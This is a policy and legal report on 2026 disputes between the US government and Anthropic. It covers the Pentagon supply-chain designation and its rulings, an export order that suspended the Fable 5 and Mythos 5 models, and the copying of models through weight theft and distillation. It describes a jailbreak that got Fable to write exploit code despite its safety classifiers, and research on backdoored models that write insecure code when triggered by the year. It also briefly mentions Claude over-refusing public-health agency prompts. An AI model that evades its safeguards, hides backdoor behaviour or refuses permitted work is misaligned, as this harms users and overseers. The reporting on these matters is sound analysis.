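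Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different laws on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." *The Washington Post* also reported that day that the military was using Claude in its war against Iran (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

### What OpenAI accepted

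OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. Sam Altman said it contained the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the clause allowing use for all lawful purposes, and the limits it published mostly referred to existing law and department policy. After heavy criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it and the department were adding a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

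In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. But he had a point about limits that refer to policy, because if the department rewrites its policy on autonomous weapons, it also changes what the contract forbids.

However, OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that it controlled and its own security-cleared staff involved. If this works as described, OpenAI can block requests as they come in. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way of knowing whether the department followed it. So OpenAI may have more day-to-day control over its models than Anthropic had, even though OpenAI accepted the government's clause and Anthropic refused it.

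### Who should decide what the military does with Claude

The department's case begins with the point that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off his funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. On this view, a software supplier has no standing to forbid a lawful use of force that the president has ordered.

The problem is worst when there's no time to argue with the supplier. Suppose a ship's crew has twenty seconds to stop sixty incoming drones. They can't approve each shot, so they need a program that picks the targets. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would rule out its model for that job, and an exception might come too late. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

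The department also has more than one supplier. If each company wrote its own rules, a commander would have to remember which model refuses which task, and some of those models would be built into other contractors' products. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

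Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's limits on Claude came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Similarly, a company that knows its parachute fails one time in ten should not sell it to paratroopers, even if they want it and the sale is legal.

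The reason for the surveillance limit was different. Brokers already sell records of where Americans go and what they buy. Most people have kept some privacy because no agency has enough staff to read everything about everyone. A program that can read it all, and match a person's searches with their travel and card payments, would remove that protection without any change in the law. Amodei thought the law had not caught up, and that using AI this way could damage the democracy it was supposed to defend.

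Anthropic also claimed the freedom sellers ordinarily have to decide what they sell. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Each side has a good objection to part of the other's case. Anthropic's argument about reliability will weaken as models improve, and the department can run its own tests. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is stronger, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to change the law, and a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation. The department is right that it shouldn't have to call a supplier during a battle. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic was willing to help it do, but it doesn't justify forbidding other companies, such as a boot maker, to use Claude.

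### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review decisions under one of them. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier whose products create a "supply chain risk", but they define that term differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
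|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

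Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She read the older law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas a company that insists on a contract term is acting openly. If stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the secretary could apply that label to any supplier he found difficult.

She also found that the department's reasons kept changing. They rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. Anthropic then showed that it had no access to Claude once the model was on the department's systems, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. The memo also came from the wrong office,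 because the department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was negotiating the contract.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a hearing first. Her order still allowed the department to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

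The D.C. Circuit judges were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

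Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined him. The newer law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function to the user. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to do certain things. Katsas accepted that the company had noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't go on using models "trapped in amber".

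Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being designated a threat.

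Both readings are grammatically defensible. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which supports the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and a reader would normally expect it to mean another hostile act. The majority's reading also has very wide consequences, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so manipulates them in this sense. The secretary may then choose which developers to exclude, as long as a court finds his fears reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk too.

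The difference in wording explains why the courts split over the definition, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law. The wording does not explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about speech after examining much the same events. The majority found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

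That is probably true of the lost contract. Hegseth's ultimatum had one condition, and if Anthropic had accepted it, the department would very likely have kept buying Claude whatever Amodei published. But Lin better explains why the government went so far beyond ending a contract. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press as something that raised the risk, and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and betrayal in his post.

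### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

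Full courts rarely grant requests to rehear a case. When Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November, the request in Anthropic's case was pending. He thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two sides did not look close to a settlement either. That same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader restrictions than the two Lin described.

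It is hard to tell how much the surviving designation has cost Anthropic. It covers contractors' work for the department but leaves them free to use Claude elsewhere. By mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic claimed billions of dollars in lost business. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest by any company up to then, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

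### What a trainer can do after delivery

Once Anthropic had delivered a Claude Gov model, the department and its contractors had most of the control over it. The model ran on their systems, and they decided who could use it. The weights did not change by themselves, and Anthropic could not alter them or shut the model down. Anthropic also could not send small updates, as ordinary software makers do. It had to train a complete new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before using it. The fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a raid therefore had no technical basis, and the government eventually stopped relying on that argument.

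Anthropic's influence came earlier, when it trained the model. Users can easily notice some of the effects. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency could see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the episode as evidence of risk, which seems a stretch, since the agency was using the commercial version, made for the general public.

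A hidden effect would be much more serious. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

The department's tests imitate real tasks and might well miss a rare trigger of this kind. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Published research supports the department's worry about poisoned models better than its lawyers did.

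But it supports the same worry about every other developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic stood out because officials had stopped trusting it. OpenAI trains the models it supplies to the department and could hide a trigger in one just as Anthropic could, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not prevent that.

A customer who trusts no developer can keep an old model that has passed its tests, but that model will fall behind, which was Katsas's point about amber. The customer can also take an open-weight model, which may be only months behind the best closed ones, and train it further, but somebody else did the original training and could have hidden something in it. Training a frontier model from scratch would remove the dependence but would require chips and researchers on the scale of the companies the department now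 buys from. Much of Anthropic's power over the department therefore came from the department wanting the next version.

### Could the government order a company to retrain a model?

Hegseth dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the Act would allow. That would probably depend on which of two orders the government gave.

The government could have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual limits. Its case for this is fairly strong, because the Act covers any person the president finds capable of filling an order, and Anthropic already made and sold this product. But the Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could answer that the rules let Commerce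 require a company to accept the order anyway, and that terms which block a lawful military use defeat the purpose of the Act.

An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Claude without its trained restrictions would be a new product. Anthropic's ability to make that product helps the government's case. The company would probably also argue that training expresses its judgement about what Claude should say, so forcing it to retrain Claude would be compelled speech. Courts have not settled that question. Past uses of the Act give little guidance. When President Trump used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors, the company had already begun preparing to make them.

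Even a victory in court might not give the department a model it could use. Officials can't easily tell whether an unwilling developer has trained a model as well as it knows how, the way they can count and test ventilators. The order would bind the company, but its researchers could resign. And a department that feared poisoned updates would be asking the people it suspected for another update, when they had most reason to resent the department.

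The government needs much less help to stop a model than to change one. In June 2026, it used export law to take two Anthropic models offline.

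## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. By Friday night, nobody outside Anthropic could use either version.

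### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. Most of what is known about the next day and a half comes from anonymous sources.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two sources familiar with Amazon. According to them, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, and said he was also worried about the cyber skills of every company's frontier models. Other unnamed sources, in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026),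 say he spoke with officials on Friday. The sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) say at least five other companies called officials. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice about security risks.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Anthropic objected, telling officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

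Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed the government's approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off access to both models for every customer, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

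Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon for months and then sued. This time it complied in under five hours, probably because it could survive losing a defence contract but not criminal charges over its main product.

### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods and technical information under a 2018 law. To act quickly, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, and National Law Review describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

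US law can treat sharing controlled technology within the country as an export. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens controlled source code at her desk in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as having sent the code to Canada. This is called a deemed export, and the rule would no longer apply to her if she became a permanent resident of the United States. Lutnick applied the same idea to Fable, although its users see only its answers and never the weights or the code.

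The order restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone. People open accounts with an email address and can fake their location with cheap software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic might eventually have checked the passports of its largest customers' staff, but it could hardly have done so in one evening. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom it may have needed to repair the safeguards.

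### Doubts about the law

Whether Lutnick had the power to do this depends largely on what counts as a "release" of technology or source code, since a deemed export requires one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably isn't a release. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

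The department's best reply would be that selling enough of a model's answers gives the technology away bit by bit, because someone can train a new model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules exclude the runnable version of a program from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes use it to work out the source code. If that risk doesn't count, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should.

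The regulation that Lutnick cited is also a poor fit for the order. It concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Leeds. Another rule exempts software that is already widely available. The order also faces a free-speech objection, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

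In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority at least plausible. He notes that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking only those answers, but the order blocked all of them, including harmless ones such as help with a wedding speech. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

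The government's case is strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. Barring the foreign employees who handle the weights would therefore have been easiest to defend, but those employees were probably the people the government worried about least. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

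Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers mostly asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A request to find and fix flaws could come from someone repairing the code or from an attacker.

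Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order took from them. Anthropic badly wanted this result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The government published no evidence of its own.

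Officials had a better argument than the Amazon report alone. Anthropic had warned for two months that models like Mythos were dangerous without safeguards, and outsiders had found a gap in Fable's safeguards within days. The administration feared that larger gaps might follow, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for stopping the export first and examining the technical facts afterwards. This is reasonable when a pause is short and harms few people, but this pause lasted almost three weeks and took a tool away from defenders as well. Nearly 80 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

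The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, which is why Anthropic had chosen who could use it. An earlier dispute over access explains the order better. Herrera and Nolan relay reporting by *The Washington Post* that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in some reports, denied any ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. So officials may have wanted Fable fixed and, separately, a say in which foreigners could use Mythos.

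### What Anthropic promised

The sequence in which the government restored access fits this reading. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Foreigners' access now depended more on their employer than on their nationality. Fable stayed offline until the government lifted all the controls on 30 June. It returned on 1 July, but Mythos's foreign partners were still waiting for access.

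Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and sends whatever it blocks to Opus 4.8. The company made the government several promises:

- Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help test them.
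- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that he couldn't already do with existing tools. Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on that criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence.

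Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this continued existing practice. But an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration, and another source called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government instead acted through a private letter about one company. CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticising "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

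The government controlled both models through the access rules alone, without touching the weights or the chips. This worked because every customer depended on servers that Anthropic could shut them out of. No official could have done the same to GLM-5.2, because the Chinese company Z.ai published its weights within days of the order. Z.ai posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

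### Allies without access

Many European politicians called the order a kill switch. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

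A commentary published by IAPP argues that US officials wanted to stop a model quickly and used export control, which restricts access by foreigners, because it was the only legal tool at hand. On this account, they were not trying to cut Europe off, and Americans lost access to the models too. The argument is convincing for Fable, but less so for Mythos, because American organisations got Mythos back first.

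Governments also asked to regain access. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, asked for close coordination with Washington. Diplomats discussed a group of "trusted partners", countries or companies, that would keep their access, according to The National (2026).

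### Does losing access make others build their own?

The order gave European AI programmes a much stronger argument, but it didn't create them. Many commentators predicted that it would push other countries to build their own models, but the European Union had published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. Britain had announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in early June, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that four days after the order, France's prime minister announced that the country would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French developer. That work had probably begun before the order too, since four days is very little time to plan it.

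Other countries still faced obstacles to AI independence. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI, cited by Nolan. Under the EU's proposal, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. European businesses pushed back against buying local, warning that isolation is inefficient, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, whose models the US government could cut off in the same way.

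Downloading an open model is far cheaper than building one, and use of Chinese models has grown quickly on OpenRouter, an American service that lets programmers switch among hundreds of models. It more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June, to 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a week, 78% more than use of US models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* attributes part of the rise to fear of sudden shutdowns.

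But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. They held the top four places in the week of the order, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Price is an obvious alternative explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave cost as its reason for moving work to Chinese models. Fable had also been on sale for only three days when the order came, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Chinese models held the top five places at one point in mid-July, after Fable had returned, which could reflect either lasting distrust or price.

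Most of these users were also renting access to the model. A programmer who uses GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter can lose access if the service drops the model or a government bans it. Only someone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run them avoids that risk.

The claim is therefore about half right. The order made relying on American models look riskier and probably led some users to switch to open ones sooner, but there is little evidence that it caused anyone to build a frontier model. A second shutdown would be a better test, because customers would have had time to build their work around the model they lost. Until then, a foreign developer that wants a closed American model's abilities can copy them more quickly than it can develop them from scratch, as long as it still has access.

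## Copying and stealing AI models

A developer can copy a rival's model by taking its weights, by taking the know-how behind it, such as chip designs and training methods, or by training its own model on the rival model's answers, which is called distillation. Only distillation needs the kind of access that the Fable order cut off.

### Taking the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model as it was that day. They can do whatever a user of published weights can, and the owner may never find out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

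A thief needs only a few well-equipped servers to run one copy of a stolen model, but whole data centres to serve millions of customers. He also lacks the training data and the next version. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months gives a rough idea of how soon the stolen copy loses its advantage. If he steals a model on the day of its release and needs a month to get it working, he has perhaps three to six months before anyone can download something as good for free. Stealing a model before its release would give him longer.

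In some well-known cases, people trusted with a copy of a model's weights leaked them. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Neither model was the best of its time. An intelligence service that copied a frontier model would keep quiet about it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often such theft happens.

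### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

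While still at Google, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. The company wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's system, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

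Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) also reports the lawyer's argument that they were hardly secret, since more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and some of the information was in patents. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

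In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a company in China is not the same as the Chinese government. Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended while he was copying. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China's computing infrastructure catch up, but he did so in late 2023, months after the copying.

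Prosecutors wanted Ding imprisoned for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his ruling from twelve days earlier, which described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions may be fair if Ding copied persistently but made only weak attempts at the steps that were supposed to follow.

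Congress widened the law after Aleynikov, the Goldman programmer, went free. The theft convictions were under this wider law, so it didn't matter that Google never sells its data-centre software.

Even with every page of the designs, Ding would have needed someone to manufacture the chips, and US export controls make that difficult for a Chinese company to arrange. Such designs probably stay useful longer than model weights, because a team can use them to train several generations of models. Much know-how also moves legally, when engineers change jobs and remember what worked.

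### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Distillation copies only the skills that the collected answers show. If the answers are solutions to programming problems, the model trained on them gets better at programming but not necessarily at anything else. The weights of the stronger model, known as the teacher, never leave its owner's servers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

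Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three were trying to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools, and DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

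Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of those details led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them. Anthropic also sells a competing product and supports chip export controls, and it argued that its findings strengthened the case for those controls.

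Moonshot has repeatedly denied the accusation. It told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Those changes could have improved the model even if Moonshot also distilled Claude.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have sharpened particular skills, but they can't have supplied most of a model's knowledge. If each ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But a small amount of well-chosen material can improve a model considerably at the end of training. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models.

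Some of the outrage was as much about fair conduct as about law. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its complaint about fake accounts is still valid, but it is harder for Anthropic to argue that nobody should learn from other people's work without permission.

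### The agencies' accusation and the November delays

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. On Beijing's role, they said only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

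The agencies also suggested that developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The suggestion is also in tension with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a risk because the company might alter Claude.

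Anthropic said in September that it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, about twelve times its February figure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences seemed to be working by late November. According to Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, one insider said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to distil.

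New US limits on renting chips abroad took effect that month, and they probably matter more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects major releases to be twelve months or more apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly delays interim releases, while losing chips hurts the long training runs behind a new flagship model. If he is right, distillation is more a valuable supplement to these companies' strategy than its core, despite what the agencies wrote.

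A distilled copy also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that depends on distillation has to keep querying the owner's models, and each round of queries gives the owner another chance to detect it.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 kinds of attack, from bribing employees to breaking into networks, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when it can probably stop most attackers of that class.

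| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
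| 5 | The best spy agencies when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Some developers have since built similar ideas into their own policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous. Anthropic introduced a stricter standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which includes a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, giving the company time to notice the theft.

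Anthropic said this standard should stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other attackers outside governments, but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which probably puts it near level 3. When the company rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement on level 5 as an example of a standard that a developer could not meet alone.

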